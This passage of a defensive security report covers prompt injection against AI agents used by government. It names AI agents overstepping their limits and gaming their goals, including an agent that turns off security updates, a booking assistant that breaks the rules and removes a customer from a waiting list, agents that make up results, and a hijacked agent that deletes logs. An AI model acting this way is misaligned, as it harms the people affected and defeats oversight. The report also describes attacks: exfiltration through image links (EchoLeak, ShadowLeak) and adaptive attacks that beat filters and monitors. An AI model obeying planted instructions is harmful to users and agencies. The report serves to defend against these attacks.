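The email had no effect when it arrived. When the employee later asked Copilot a question about work, Copilot could retrieve the email along with internal messages and documents and place them all in one input.

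The attacker could obtain sensitive details from the mail and files the employee was allowed to open. Copilot couldn't send mail itself, but it could put those details in the web address of an image in its answer. The program displaying the answer then requested the image automatically, which sent the details to the attacker. The employee would have seen at most an image that failed to load.

Microsoft had three safeguards in place. A classifier screened incoming text for injections, but it missed an email worded as though for a human reader. A filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers, but it didn't recognise every way of writing a link. A third safeguard allowed images only from approved addresses, but one approved Microsoft service would pass a request on to an outside server. The attackers got past these reasonable safeguards one at a time, which is a reason not to multiply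 the failure rates of several layers as though they were independent.

Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, so customers had nothing to install, and the flaw became public on 11 June. The company reported no known use of it against customers. Reddy and Gujral add that Microsoft reportedly introduced options to keep outside communications out of Copilot's input in certain contexts. An agency that uses such an option restores a boundary between Copilot and outside mail, but Copilot can no longer draw on that mail in its answers.

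*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft rated the severity of the Copilot flaw 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. Neither score measures how likely an attack was. Both records list the attack as needing no privileges and no action by the victim, although the employee did have to use Copilot as normal.

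Researchers showed that EchoLeak, a prompt injection attack on Copilot, could steal data, but it has no known victims and an earlier flaw in the same product came close. Reddy and Gujral therefore claim too much when they call it the first known case of a prompt injection causing actual data theft from a product in use. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes the earlier attack, from February 2024, in which a phishing email made Copilot search the inbox and hide what it found in a link. The user still had to click the link, and Microsoft fixed the flaw that July. EchoLeak needed no click, so agencies can't protect against it by teaching staff to distrust links.

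A related flaw, ShadowLeak, affected ChatGPT's Deep Research function when a user had connected it to a Gmail account. Hidden text in an email could make the agent find sensitive messages and visit a web address containing their contents. Because the agent ran on OpenAI's servers, the request could bypass the user's browser, and an agency that monitored only its own network could have seen nothing unusual. OpenAI fixed the flaw in early August 2025, and no campaign against real victims is on record.

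### Attackers who adapt to the defence

Testers measure resistance to such attacks by the attack success rate, the share of attempts or attacked scenarios in which the attacker achieves their goal. This rate depends heavily on whether the attacker is allowed to adapt to the defence.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, demonstrated this in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025. CAISI uses "agent hijacking" to mean indirect prompt injection against an agent. It tested an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, using AgentDojo, a test suite from ETH Zurich in which an agent does office tasks with simulated tools and comes across planted instructions. The strongest existing attack hijacked the agent in 11 percent of cases. CAISI and its British counterpart AISI then wrote new attacks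 for this model, using some of the tasks to develop them and others to test them, and the rate rose to 81 percent. The new attacks also worked in three simulated settings they were not designed for. The rates are now out of date, but the gap between them suggests that later tests should include attacks written for the model being tested.

Nasr and colleagues examined twelve published defences in the same spirit, most of which had originally reported success rates near zero for the attacker. Their automated attacks run in a loop: a program proposes wordings, scores how well each one works, keeps the best and revises them. They also held a contest with more than 500 human participants. Most of the twelve defences fell to attack success rates above 90 percent, and the results show where each type fails:

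- **Marking and reminding.** One technique, Spotlighting, marks off some of the text so that the model can tell sources apart, and another repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Against AgentDojo's fixed attacks, success rates fell as low as 1 percent. The adaptive attack exceeded 95 percent against both. Some planted texts presented the hostile task as a necessary step towards the user's own, so reminding the model of the user's request didn't help.
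- **Training.** MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, had reported 2 percent on the same benchmark, and the adaptive attack reached 96 percent. Attacks on models with this kind of training mostly succeeded by imitating the system's own instructions.
- **Filters.** A separate model checks text for signs of an attack. Three such detectors let through more than 90 percent of adaptive attacks and a fourth, PIGuard, 71 percent. Many of the successful texts looked like routine office notices, and a filter strict enough to catch those would also block a good deal of honest mail.
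- **Hidden checks.** MELON runs the model a second time on a dummy task and compares the actions. It failed against 76 percent of attacks that knew nothing about it, and against 95 percent of those that did.

These rates come from different benchmarks, and Nasr and colleagues warn against using them to rank the defences. The attackers also had resources that a foreign service might lack, such as large amounts of computing power and, for the filters, the detector's confidence score after each try. But the human participants had only limited feedback, and on a selected subset of cases they collectively succeeded every time, compared with 69 percent for the automated search.

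Zhan, Fang and colleagues reached a similar result with different defences. In *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, they bypassed all eight that they tested, with success rates above 50 percent. Adapting an attack no longer takes rare skill. *Locks Tested Without Burglars* reports that ordinary AI coding assistants could read a defence's code, work out its hidden assumptions and write attacks to exploit them, which raised success rates against three defences by up to 50 to 60 percent.

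Fixed tests overstate how well a defence works, partly because its developers often know the attacks in advance and may have trained on them. The attacks are also old ones that worked on earlier models. A real attacker will use something else and keep changing it until it works. Filters and markings are still useful because they stop the crude, copied injections that make up most of what researchers have found on the web. For this reason, Nasr and colleagues recommend detectors as one limited part of a larger defence. An agency that buys a detector should not expect it to stop an intelligence service.

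### Many attempts

Models vary their output from run to run, so an attack that fails once may succeed on the next try. In CAISI's experiments with the 2024 model, the average success rate across five hostile tasks rose from 57 percent after one attempt to 80 percent after 25 attempts at each task. The second figure matters more when an attacker can keep sending emails.

CAISI also advised against relying on averages across tasks. One of its five tasks was to send a harmless email to a stranger, while another was to download and run a malicious program. The two tasks count equally in the average, although the program could give the attacker control of the whole computer.

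The security company Gray Swan ran a much larger test as a public competition, with sponsorship from AISI and help from several AI developers. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios and succeeded 8,648 times, or in roughly 3 percent of attempts. The success rate was lowest against Claude Opus 4.5, at 0.5 percent, and highest against Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 8.5 percent. Newer models have since replaced most of the 13, so these scores are also out of date.

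An attack counted only if the agent carried out the harmful action and its final answer gave no sign of it. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent mail. A planted text makes it mark a message about a critical contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary, which otherwise looks normal, so the user misses the deadline. Most agents keep a record of their actions, but Dziemian and colleagues point out that it is usually too long and complex for a user to check. A government office that relies on staff to notice odd behaviour therefore has little protection against such attacks.

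The organisers describe their rates as an upper bound on vulnerability to attacks of this type, because participants saw the conversation beforehand and knew which action to aim for. This accounts for attackers' information but not their skill, since the rates average over beginners and experts. A small group of skilled participants produced a disproportionate share of the successes, so an expert would do better than the average. Successes also grew roughly in proportion to attempts, with no sign that participants were running out of ideas.

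Certain attack templates worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and across several model families. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* adds that attacks that beat the more robust models were especially likely to work on weaker ones, but the reverse was not true. An adversary who can't reach a government's own assistant therefore has reason to practise on the most resistant model available to the public.

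### The 2026 system cards

Opus 5 was released in July 2026, and its card contains the most detailed attack success rates that any developer had published by then. One test used 1,130 attacks from a later round of Gray Swan's competition, across 28 new scenarios. Attackers succeeded against Opus 5 0.2 percent of the time with one attempt and 2.0 percent with 15. The best model from another company, Muse Spark, had a rate of 16.5 percent with 15 attempts. The rates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were 3.1 percent with one attempt and 20.0 percent with 15, and those for two smaller GPT-5.6 models were 30.4 and 43.9 percent with 15.

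Anthropic ran this comparison itself and tested competitors through their public services, which may have included extra safeguards. It also fixed the list of attacks in advance, choosing those that worked on many models. By the standard of Nasr and colleagues, such a test shows how well Opus 5 resists known attacks but is weaker evidence of how well it would resist new ones.

The card therefore adds tests with attackers that refine their methods. For coding, the attacker had trained on earlier models. For computer use, in which the model operates a screen with mouse and keyboard, the attacker could train on the test cases. For browser use, professional testers wrote the attacks. The table gives Anthropic's results for Opus 5 with extended reasoning on.

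| Setting | Attempts per scenario | Successful attempts | Scenarios with at least one success | The same two rates with added safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 0.18%; 4 of 40 |
| Computer use | 200 | 0.54% | 1 of 14 | 0.25%; 1 of 14 |
| Browser use | 10 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0%; 0 of 129 |

Attacks on coding and computer use succeed at almost the same rate per attempt, but repeated attempts eventually succeeded in a third of the coding scenarios and only one of the computer-use scenarios. All the computer-use successes, about 15 out of 2,800 attempts, came from that one scenario, where roughly one attempt in 13 worked. The computer-use average of 0.54 percent would badly mislead an agency whose agent did that job. For the same reason, one cannot simply extrapolate from one attempt to many, as the section on calculating the risk discusses.

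The added safeguards for coding and computer use are probes, which inspect what a tool returns before the model acts on it. They cut successful attempts by about two thirds in coding, but made no measurable difference to computer use with extended reasoning off. The browser test added a classifier that blocks dangerous actions, and no attacks succeeded. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* treated this result as grounds for optimism, but noted that OpenAI had conceded in December that the problem may never be fully solved. Even if the 129 scenarios were a fair sample of real attacks, zero successes would be compatible with a true rate of about 2 percent of scenarios. Anthropic argues that an attacker must defeat the probes and the classifier independently, but EchoLeak's attackers also faced several layers of defence and defeated them.

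Still, the case for training as a reply to the NCSC has become much stronger. In November 2025, a single strong attack succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in 4.7 percent of cases and 100 attempts succeeded in 63 percent, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. In February 2026, VentureBeat reported that attackers given 200 attempts at Opus 4.6 in a graphical interface succeeded 78.6 percent of the time. In July, attacks in the comparable test succeeded against Opus 5 in one of 14 scenarios. Boris Cherny of Anthropic, quoted in Simon Willison's Weblog (2026), considers the new model "very hard to prompt inject successfully". The evidence supports him for known kinds of attack and for this one supplier.

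Progress has been uneven, though. Without safeguards, Anthropic's Mythos 5 failed in 71 of the 129 browser scenarios, although it did slightly better than Opus 5 in coding. Opus 4.6 let no attack through in a coding test in February, while the later Opus 4.8 failed in 23 of 40 coding scenarios in July. The model may have become weaker or the attacks stronger, but either way, the February result was a poor predictor of the July one. Opus 4.5 scored 0.5 percent in Gray Swan's competition and 4.7 percent on an older Gray Swan benchmark, so a model's rate depends on the test. Anthropic had also not yet opened the live contest that rewards outsiders for breaking the model, which supplied independent evidence for its earlier cards.

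These results support the NCSC's claim that there is no guarantee, but they also suggest that the risk need not stay high. They have limited bearing on the assistants that most American defence staff use, because the fullest figures are for Claude, which GenAI.mil doesn't offer. VentureBeat compared the safety documents of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta after the release of Opus 4.8 and found that they differ in what they disclose about prompt injection, which makes quick comparisons unreliable. A buyer who wants a rate for Gemini for Government or ChatGPT Mil, with that product's own instructions, filters and connected data, will have to ask the supplier for an adaptive test of that configuration or commission one.

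## Permissions, tools and agents

An agency can't be sure that a model will ignore a planted instruction, but it can decide what the assistant can do if the model follows it. David C advises designers to assume the worst case, in which an injection does as much damage as giving the attacker direct access to the assistant's tools. Two assistants that run the same model and are vulnerable to the same share of attacks can therefore carry very different risks if their tools differ.

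### One planted instruction in three systems

Suppose a company bidding for a catering contract at an army base hides instructions in its proposal for any assistant that reads it to find messages about competing bids, send them to an outside address and delete the traces.

If a contracts officer pastes a bidder's proposal into a chatbot that only answers questions, an instruction planted in the proposal can at most slant the summary in the bidder's favour, because the chatbot has nothing to search. This limit holds only if the software displaying the answer doesn't load images or links automatically. The EchoLeak vulnerability allowed data to leak that way.

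An assistant that can read the officer's whole mailbox could find the competing bids and include them in its answer. The officer has the right to read those messages, so nothing has leaked yet, but a single mistake in the display software could now leak them. A slanted answer is also more convincing when it cites real messages. The attacker no longer needs the officer to paste anything, because any question that makes the assistant retrieve the proposal can trigger the attack.

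An agent that can send and delete messages and make payments could carry out the whole instruction. A different instruction could make it pay a false invoice. The officer might find out weeks later from an auditor, and might not be able to recover the money or the messages.

The model and the sentence are the same in all three cases. An attack success rate of 0.2 percent per attempt might be acceptable for the chatbot but alarming for an agent that pays invoices. An agency that upgrades from the chatbot to the agent therefore greatly increases its risk, even though the model's test results haven't changed.

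### The confused deputy

The third system is an example of a confused deputy, which requires three conditions:

1. A component holds a privilege, such as the right to approve payments.
2. Someone without that privilege can influence what the component does.
3. The component uses the privilege for that person's benefit, because the check on the action looks at the component's rights and ignores who is behind the request.

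The attacker doesn't steal a password or pretend to be anyone. Developers of ordinary software can fix the flaw by passing the requester's identity with each request and checking that person's rights. This is hard to do with a language model, because the model generates each tool call from an input that mixes the officer's request, the agency's instructions and a stranger's text, and the call doesn't show which of them prompted it.

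In May 2026, the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, published joint guidance on agents. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* describes an imaginary procurement agent that goes wrong in stages:

1. An organisation lets the agent handle procurement approvals and messages to vendors. To avoid delays, it grants broad access to financial systems, email and contracts.
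2. It evaluates these permissions only once, when it deploys the agent.
3. Other agents come to rely on the procurement agent's outputs and trust its actions without checking them.
4. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow, one that the organisation had considered low-risk.
5. Through that tool, the attacker sends the agent carefully worded requests. The agent changes contracts and approves payments, which the attacker could not have done as a normal user.
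6. The audit log records a trusted agent taking actions that it was allowed to take, so no alert goes off and investigators start late.

A reviewer checking the agent's permissions after a year would have found the same list as on the first day, but the number of other agents that trusted it had changed. Reviewers therefore also have to check who acts on an agent's output. The most effective single fix would be to let the agent prepare payments but not approve them, because this would limit the loss even if every other safeguard failed.

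The log should record the agent's name, its action, and which tool or document supplied the text that led to the action. Without that source, an investigator can't tell an attack from normal use. David C adds that attackers usually have to refine an attack, so failed tool calls can reveal one early. An attacker who has practised on a similar product will leave fewer failed calls.

### Five categories of risk

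The guidance sorts the risks of agents into five categories. One is *privilege* risk, which arises when an agent has more access than its task needs. The procurement agent is an example. More ordinary examples are a calendar bot that can see everyone's meetings and an email assistant that can write to any inbox.

*Design and configuration* risks come from how an organisation puts the system together. In the guidance's scenario, an agent sorts customer support tickets and looks up account details. The organisation adds another company's scheduling component without a thorough review, and the system checks permissions only at start-up. When an attacker takes over the component, the agent still relies on the start-up decision to allow access. Poor separation then lets the attacker reach the agents that handle billing and refunds. A government agent with the same design could keep using an official's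 access after the official has lost it.

*Behaviour* risks include an agent that does what it was told in a way nobody wanted. For example, an agent told to keep a server running might switch off security updates because they require a restart. This kind of shortcut is called specification gaming. In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) applied this category to a case ABC News had reported. An AI assistant asked to book gym classes changed the booking system to reserve them earlier than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and couldn't undo it. OpenAI's agent in the Medicare portal belongs in the same category.

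*Structural* risks arise between tightly connected agents. The guidance describes a hypothetical case in which a small flaw makes several agents keep revising their plans and handing each other unclear tasks until the system runs short of computing power. Some agents then invent results, which others accept as true, and one agent picks a malicious tool whose instructions spread to neighbouring agents. Testers who examined each agent separately might have found nothing wrong.

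*Accountability* risks concern what happens after an error. If a chain of agents approves a wrong payment, each agent may have made only a small part of the decision and logged it in a different place. The organisation then can't establish which part was wrong, who is responsible or how to prevent it from happening again.

These categories overlap. In the guidance's example of behaviour risk, an insider asks a software update agent to install a patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent deletes the logs, although the insider doesn't belong to the privileged IT group. This is also a confused deputy problem, and the organisation could have prevented it by denying the agent write access to the logs. The categories are a good checklist for finding risks, but an assessor who adds up the risks in each would count some of them twice.

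### Memory, identities and third-party tools

Agents also have entry points, such as stored memory, that a chatbot lacks or has only in a weaker form. Suppose the caterer's proposal contains the sentence "The section head allows outside reviewers to see bid comparisons", and the assistant saves it as a fact about the project. Weeks later, an agent could treat that note as permission. If the project is shared, the agent may be working for a colleague who never saw the proposal.

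*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* recommends treating every write to memory as a security decision. The software should record where each entry came from and store facts separately from rules. It should stop untrusted text from creating any entry that grants permission, let doubtful entries expire, and check authorisation again when a stored entry leads to a consequential action. With these controls, the assistant saves people less work, because entries expire and it has to ask again.

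Agents also need identities, because they log in to services and to one another with secret keys or tokens. An attacker who steals a key can act in the agent's name without having to confuse it. If several agents share one key, the theft exposes all of them, and the logs can't show which one acted. The Five Eyes agencies recommend giving each agent its own cryptographic identity, listing every agent in a registry and refusing access to any that isn't listed. They also recommend keys that expire when a job is finished, which shortens the time a thief can use them.

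The model chooses a third-party tool by reading a description supplied by the tool's maker, and the Australian Signals Directorate warns that models more often choose tools with persuasive descriptions. Attackers can also publish a tool under a name that resembles a legitimate one. Even a legitimate tool may load new software after the agency has approved it, or return a result that contains instructions. *Compositional Threat Analysis* recommends digitally signing each description, showing reviewers its full text, including anything hidden, and requiring new approval after every change. It also recommends preventing one tool from silently passing on data that the agent obtained through another. For example, a translation service should not receive a whole mailbox in order to translate one message.

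### Defences outside the model

Computers once had a similar problem, because they keep programs and data in the same memory and attackers could insert data that the machine then ran as a program. In response, operating systems began marking areas of memory as either writable or executable. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) makes this comparison and notes that language models have no widely adopted equivalent. It therefore uses ordinary software outside the model to check every tool call before carrying it out. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) conjectures that persistent attackers will always get past a separation that exists only inside the model. Attacks on the newest models rarely succeed, which is some evidence against that conjecture, but checking tool calls is still worthwhile because it limits the damage a rare successful attack can do.

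#### Lowering privileges

David C relays a rule from a discussion on the social network X that while a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. No agency would let an unknown sender search its files, so an assistant shouldn't be able to search them while reading that sender's mail.

The rule gives strong protection but makes agents much less useful. The logistics officer who asked for a comparison of three contractors' delivery dates could no longer have it emailed to her section head, because contractors can't send mail from her account. According to The Record, the rule's author acknowledged that it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents".

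Software can apply a similar rule automatically by attaching a label to every piece of data. Anything derived from both trusted and untrusted data counts as untrusted, and anything derived from both public and secret data counts as secret (*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, 2026). A policy can then forbid sending email on the basis of untrusted text, or sending a secret to someone who isn't authorised to read it.

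A model mixes everything it reads. If it has read one hostile web page and 50 internal documents, nobody can prove which of them shaped a given sentence in its output. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) concludes that, for now, the software must assume that every output carries the labels of everything the model has read. One outside email can therefore make an entire conversation untrusted, and the agent can do very little for the rest of it.

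#### Separating the plan from the data

Another approach is to keep hostile text away from the model that decides what to do. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways of building an agent to stop untrusted text from triggering a consequential action, though none of them blocks every attack.

| Pattern | How it works | What hostile text can still do |
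|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Nothing, unless it is in the user's own request |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads any outside data | Change the details of those calls, such as the body of a mail |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a narrow answer, such as yes or no | Falsify the answer about its own document |
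| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools but sees no outside text; another reads the text but has no tools | Distort what the reading model returns |
| Code then execute | The model writes a program that calls the tools and the reading models | Distort the content that the program passes on |
| Context minimisation | The software deletes the user's request from the input before the model writes its reply | Influence the steps before the deletion |

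CaMeL, which researchers at Google and ETH Zurich presented in 2025, follows the code-then-execute pattern. In the logistics officer's case, the planning model would receive only her request. It would write a short program to open the project folder, have a reading model extract the delivery dates, look up the policy, compare the dates with it and mail the result to the section head. An instruction hidden in one proposal could not add a recipient or another search, because the program is complete before the system opens the proposals.

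The sentence could still falsify the comparison. If one reading model handles all three proposals together, a dishonest bidder might even change its competitors' dates. Adding the map-reduce pattern would help. A separate model reads each proposal and may return only a date, and ordinary software compares the dates. The bidder can then lie only about its own delivery date, which it could have done openly in the proposal.

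Email assistants are harder to protect because their output is free text. If the officer asks for a reply to an attacker's message, the plan has to include reading the message and writing back. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that an injection could make the assistant look up extra information and hide it in the reply in invisible characters. The dual-LLM design has a similar weakness. The reading model can't send anything, but it can draft a reply with hidden content, which the planning model then sends without seeing it. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend combining patterns and building agents for specific applications, since they doubt that anyone can secure a general-purpose agent with current models.

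#### The cost in completed tasks

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues discuss drawbacks without measuring them. Microsoft researchers Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) measured them for their own design, FIDES, in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*. They ran it on AgentDojo, the suite of simulated office tasks that CAISI also used. FIDES labels data and checks each tool call against a policy. It also hides untrusted text from the planning model by storing it in named containers, which the model can pass to a tool without reading.

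The table shows the percentage of tasks each design completed when nobody attacked it, and the number of injections that succeeded in a separate test with attacks. All results come from GPT-4o, an older model.

| Design | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack messages | Successful injections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain agent, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 | 152 |
| Plain agent, with checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 | 0 |
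| FIDES, no checks | 63.5 | 50.0 | 65.0 | 63.8 | 21 |
| FIDES, with checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 | 0 |

The plain agent with checks comes close to following the rule of lowering privileges. Under this restriction it stopped every injection but completed only 37.5 percent of the banking tasks, down from 98.8 percent without the checks. FIDES recovers part of the loss by keeping untrusted text out of the planning model's input. Averaged over the four settings, the unprotected agent completed about 84 percent of tasks, the plain agent with checks 42 percent, and FIDES 50 percent. With a stronger model, OpenAI's o1, FIDES led the plain agent with checks by 16 percentage points instead of 8. Part of the loss therefore comes from the model's difficulty using the containers, and should shrink as models improve.

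Costa and colleagues sorted tasks by whether the next step depends on what the agent finds in untrusted data. "Summarise my last three emails and send the summary to a colleague" involves the same steps whatever the emails contain, but the steps in "If one of them asks for a meeting, put it in my calendar" depend on the emails' contents. Tasks of the second type made up 5 percent of the office tasks and 44 percent of the banking tasks. An agency could estimate how much it stands to lose by sorting its own tasks in the same way before buying an agent.

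FIDES can handle some of these tasks by limiting the reading model's output to yes or no. A hostile email could still cause a false yes, and therefore a false calendar entry, but a one-word answer can't carry an instruction.

The zero in the last column comes from a fixed set of attacks, and Nasr and colleagues showed that such sets reveal little about defences that try to recognise an attack. That matters less here, because a policy that forbids a payment doesn't depend on how the attacker words the request. But Costa and colleagues also didn't count attacks that altered a text without changing the agent's actions or leaking secrets. Those attacks could still do harm if an official acted on an altered summary.

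#### What attackers can still do

Attackers who can't get round the policy may attack the labels and the extracted data. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) tested CaMeL with attacks that forge the marks separating one piece of data from the next, so that the reading model extracts the wrong values. These attacks succeeded 49.1 percent of the time without a defence. Separating the planning model from the data cut the rate to 25.0 percent. Adding CaMeL's normal label tracking cut it only to 23.1 percent, because the program lost the "untrusted" label when the reading model extracted a value. Only the strictest setting, which also tracks indirect influence, cut the rate to zero. An ordinary programming error can make a sound design fail, so buyers should ask for tests of the finished product. Complete policies would also be much harder to write for a real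 office than for a benchmark.

Several 2026 projects try to strengthen the guarantee or let agents complete more tasks under it. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, 2026) describes a small programming language for agents in which every value carries a label. A mathematical proof shows that untrusted inputs can't influence protected results, even if the attacker chooses all of those inputs. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, an agent written in the language resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. It completed about as many tasks as CaMeL does with its policy checks off, and CaMeL completes only half as many with them on. This suggests that much of the drop in completed tasks measured in 2025 was avoidable, at least for banking tasks.

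*Bounded Agents* (2026) limits the authority that one agent can pass to another, a limit that the procurement agent's neighbours lacked. In tests with the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6, its rules reduced the task completion rate by 8.6 percentage points. This was much less than in the FIDES experiments, but a simulated human approved some of the actions that the rules would otherwise have blocked. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) surveys further designs, including a version of CaMeL in which agents exchange instructions and data through separate channels. All of these results come from research prototypes on simulated tasks, so they show that the protection is possible but give little indication of how a commercial government assistant with thousands of tools and untidy file permissions would perform.

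### Human approval

Most products use a simpler safeguard, which is to ask the user for approval before acting. The Five Eyes agencies want a person to approve actions where a mistake would be serious, such as resetting a system, sending data out of the network or deleting important records. They say the system's designers or operators must decide which actions need approval. An agent that makes this decision itself could be manipulated into skipping the approval step.

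Approval works best when the person can see everything that matters. The contracts officer would probably notice if an agent wanted to mail competing bids to an unknown address. She would be less likely to notice a reply that contained the same information in invisible characters. Software developers face a similar problem when a hijacked coding agent adds a single line that will later fetch a malicious package. Exempting mail within the agency from approval is also risky, even though such mail can't leak anything to outsiders. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that a hijacked assistant could use it to ask a colleague to ignore an alert.

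People also get tired of confirming harmless actions. Williams reported in *Pentagon staff embracing vibe coding* that staff-built agents on GenAI.mil ran about 25,000 sessions a day in spring 2026. If each session required two approvals, staff would click "approve" about 50,000 times a day, almost always for something legitimate. Attackers can exploit this habit of approving, and OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, includes such attacks in its top ten risks for agents. Microsoft summarises the category as abusing users' trust to obtain unsafe approvals.

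No one knows how much protection approval prompts still provide after staff have been clicking through them for a few months. Costa and colleagues and Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn of fatigue, but neither group measured it, and the simulated approver in *Bounded Agents* was not subject to it. An agency could measure the effect by occasionally inserting a harmless test request that staff should refuse. Until it has those results, its risk assessment shouldn't assume that approval stops nearly every attack.

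Asking officials fewer and more specific questions would help. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* mentions a design called Prudentia that separates trusting a piece of data from approving an action. An official could confirm that a contractor's new bank details are correct without approving a payment to that account. A single "approve" button combines the two decisions, and a busy person will probably check only one.

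### Agents built by staff

The defences described so far assume that a specialist designs the agent, but on GenAI.mil anyone can build one with Agent Designer. The Pentagon had counted 103,000 agents by mid-April. Defense One's *How to scale agents across defense and national security agencies*, a page sponsored by Google, claims that staff have now deployed more than half a million, including 40,000 created in the first week. The higher figure comes from a supplier and may include agents that people tried once and abandoned. Use of the platform as a whole has also grown, and in September Graham (2026) reported that *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*.

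Someone who builds an agent chooses which data it reads, which tools it can call, who may use it and whose access rights it works with. These are security decisions, though builders often don't realise it. Many organisations build agents with Microsoft's Copilot Studio. According to Microsoft, these agents normally work with the rights of the person using them, but the maker can switch an agent to the maker's own rights. If a personnel officer did this and shared the agent with the whole organisation, colleagues could ask it about files that only the officer may open. The agent would then be a confused deputy, even without hostile text or an outside attacker.

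Copilot Studio warns the maker about this setting before publication, and also when an agent is open to anyone with the link or to the entire organisation. These warnings are useful, but they leave the decision to the maker who chose the setting. In February, Microsoft (2026) listed ten mistakes it had repeatedly seen in real organisations, including agents that makers had shared too widely, left without a login or given excessive privileges. Microsoft also warns that such tools let non-technical staff deploy agents without a central security review. The company sells products that find these problems, and this evidence does not show that GenAI.mil has them. GenAI.mil's agents run on unclassified networks and, as Williams put it, "within defined boundaries".

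It is unclear from public reporting who defines those boundaries or whether anyone reviews an individual agent before colleagues start using it. The authorisation to operate covers the platform, but an agent that reads outside mail and can change records creates a risk that the official who signed the authorisation may never have considered.

Reviewing every agent by hand would be a large but feasible task. At ten minutes each, half a million agents would take about 83,000 hours, or roughly 40 people working for a year. Ten minutes may be enough for an agent that drafts award citations from a template, but not for one that can write to a supply database. According to *Cameron Stanley* (Edwards, 2026), the department is also testing AI agents that do part of the paperwork for authorisations. An AI agent could review that many agents, but it would read descriptions written by the people whose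 agents it reviews, so it would need the same protection against planted instructions as any other agent.

The Pentagon's GenAI Task Force builds agents together with the units that will use them, then relies on trained "champions" to introduce the agents elsewhere, MeriTalk reported. One agent, built for the World Cup with staff from the FBI, the Coast Guard and the military, cut a reporting task from 20 minutes to 90 seconds. With this approach, someone who understands permissions is present when a unit chooses the permissions for its agent, but a small team can't do this for hundreds of thousands of agents.

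The most practical approach is to base the level of review on an agent's permissions. Staff could build agents without approval if the agents read only what their user may already read and only produce text for that user to check. The platform would enforce those limits, so safety wouldn't depend on the maker's judgement. A specialist would have to approve an agent before it could send or delete data, make payments or use its maker's access rights, and before it could read text from outside sources while holding any of these permissions. A registry would list an owner for each approved agent and suspend the agent when that person changes jobs, which happens often in the armed forces. Most of the popular agents on GenAI.mil, which draft reports for a human to check, could probably remain exempt from approval.

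## Disclosure without any break-in

An assistant can disclose sensitive information without being hijacked, even if it reads only what its user is allowed to read and only writes text for that user to check. Staff may paste official material into a tool their agency never approved. Retrieval may show a user files that an administrator shared too widely years ago. An answer may combine individually harmless records into a conclusion that should be secret. Prompts and answers also accumulate in logs, which become worth stealing.

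### Unapproved tools, and new features in approved ones

Shadow AI means AI tools or built-in AI features that staff use for official work without approval or security review. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which vets people and companies for access to classified US information, published a bulletin on shadow AI in June 2026. The agency warned of data leaks and other security risks, according to NOTUS's *Pentagon Broadens AI Tools to Include ChatGPT and Grok*. The bulletin covers both staff use of outside tools and AI features that appear in already-approved software.

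An agency can block a public chatbot's web address, but AI features built into approved software are harder to stop. Brandon Dixon, co-founder of the security company Ent, described a case at a hospitality company to MeriTalk. Its human resources staff were allowed to use WhatsApp. After WhatsApp added Meta's AI assistant, which the company had not approved, they uploaded sensitive records through it. Dixon sells security software and didn't name the company, so this is an anecdote, but the same thing could happen whenever an update changes what an approved product does. An agency could require suppliers to deliver new AI features switched off.

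Negligence by insiders costs each organisation an average of $10.3 million a year, according to a survey by the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, for the security company DTEX. The survey summary, Ponemon Institute's *2026 Cost of Insider Risks* (2026), reports an average of 13.8 incidents a year at $747,107 each. These include negligence of every kind, such as unsecured devices and forgotten software updates, and the summary gives no separate amount for AI. Some accounts nevertheless present the $10.3 million as the cost of shadow AI. A web page for the survey, Ponemon Institute and DTEX's *2026 Cost of Insider Risks Global Report* (2026), lists it under a heading about "the cost of shadow AI", and Infosecurity Magazine's *Cost of Insider Incidents Surges 20% to Nearly $20m* described the negligence behind it as "driven by shadow AI".

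The sample also limits what the figure can show. Ponemon interviewed 8,750 IT and security staff at 354 organisations, all of which had already had at least one serious insider incident. DTEX, which sells products that monitor insiders, adds in *Insider Risk Costs Hit $19.5M USD Per Year* (2026) that 73 percent worry about unauthorised AI use creating invisible routes for data to leave. That percentage measures concern, not how much data has left.

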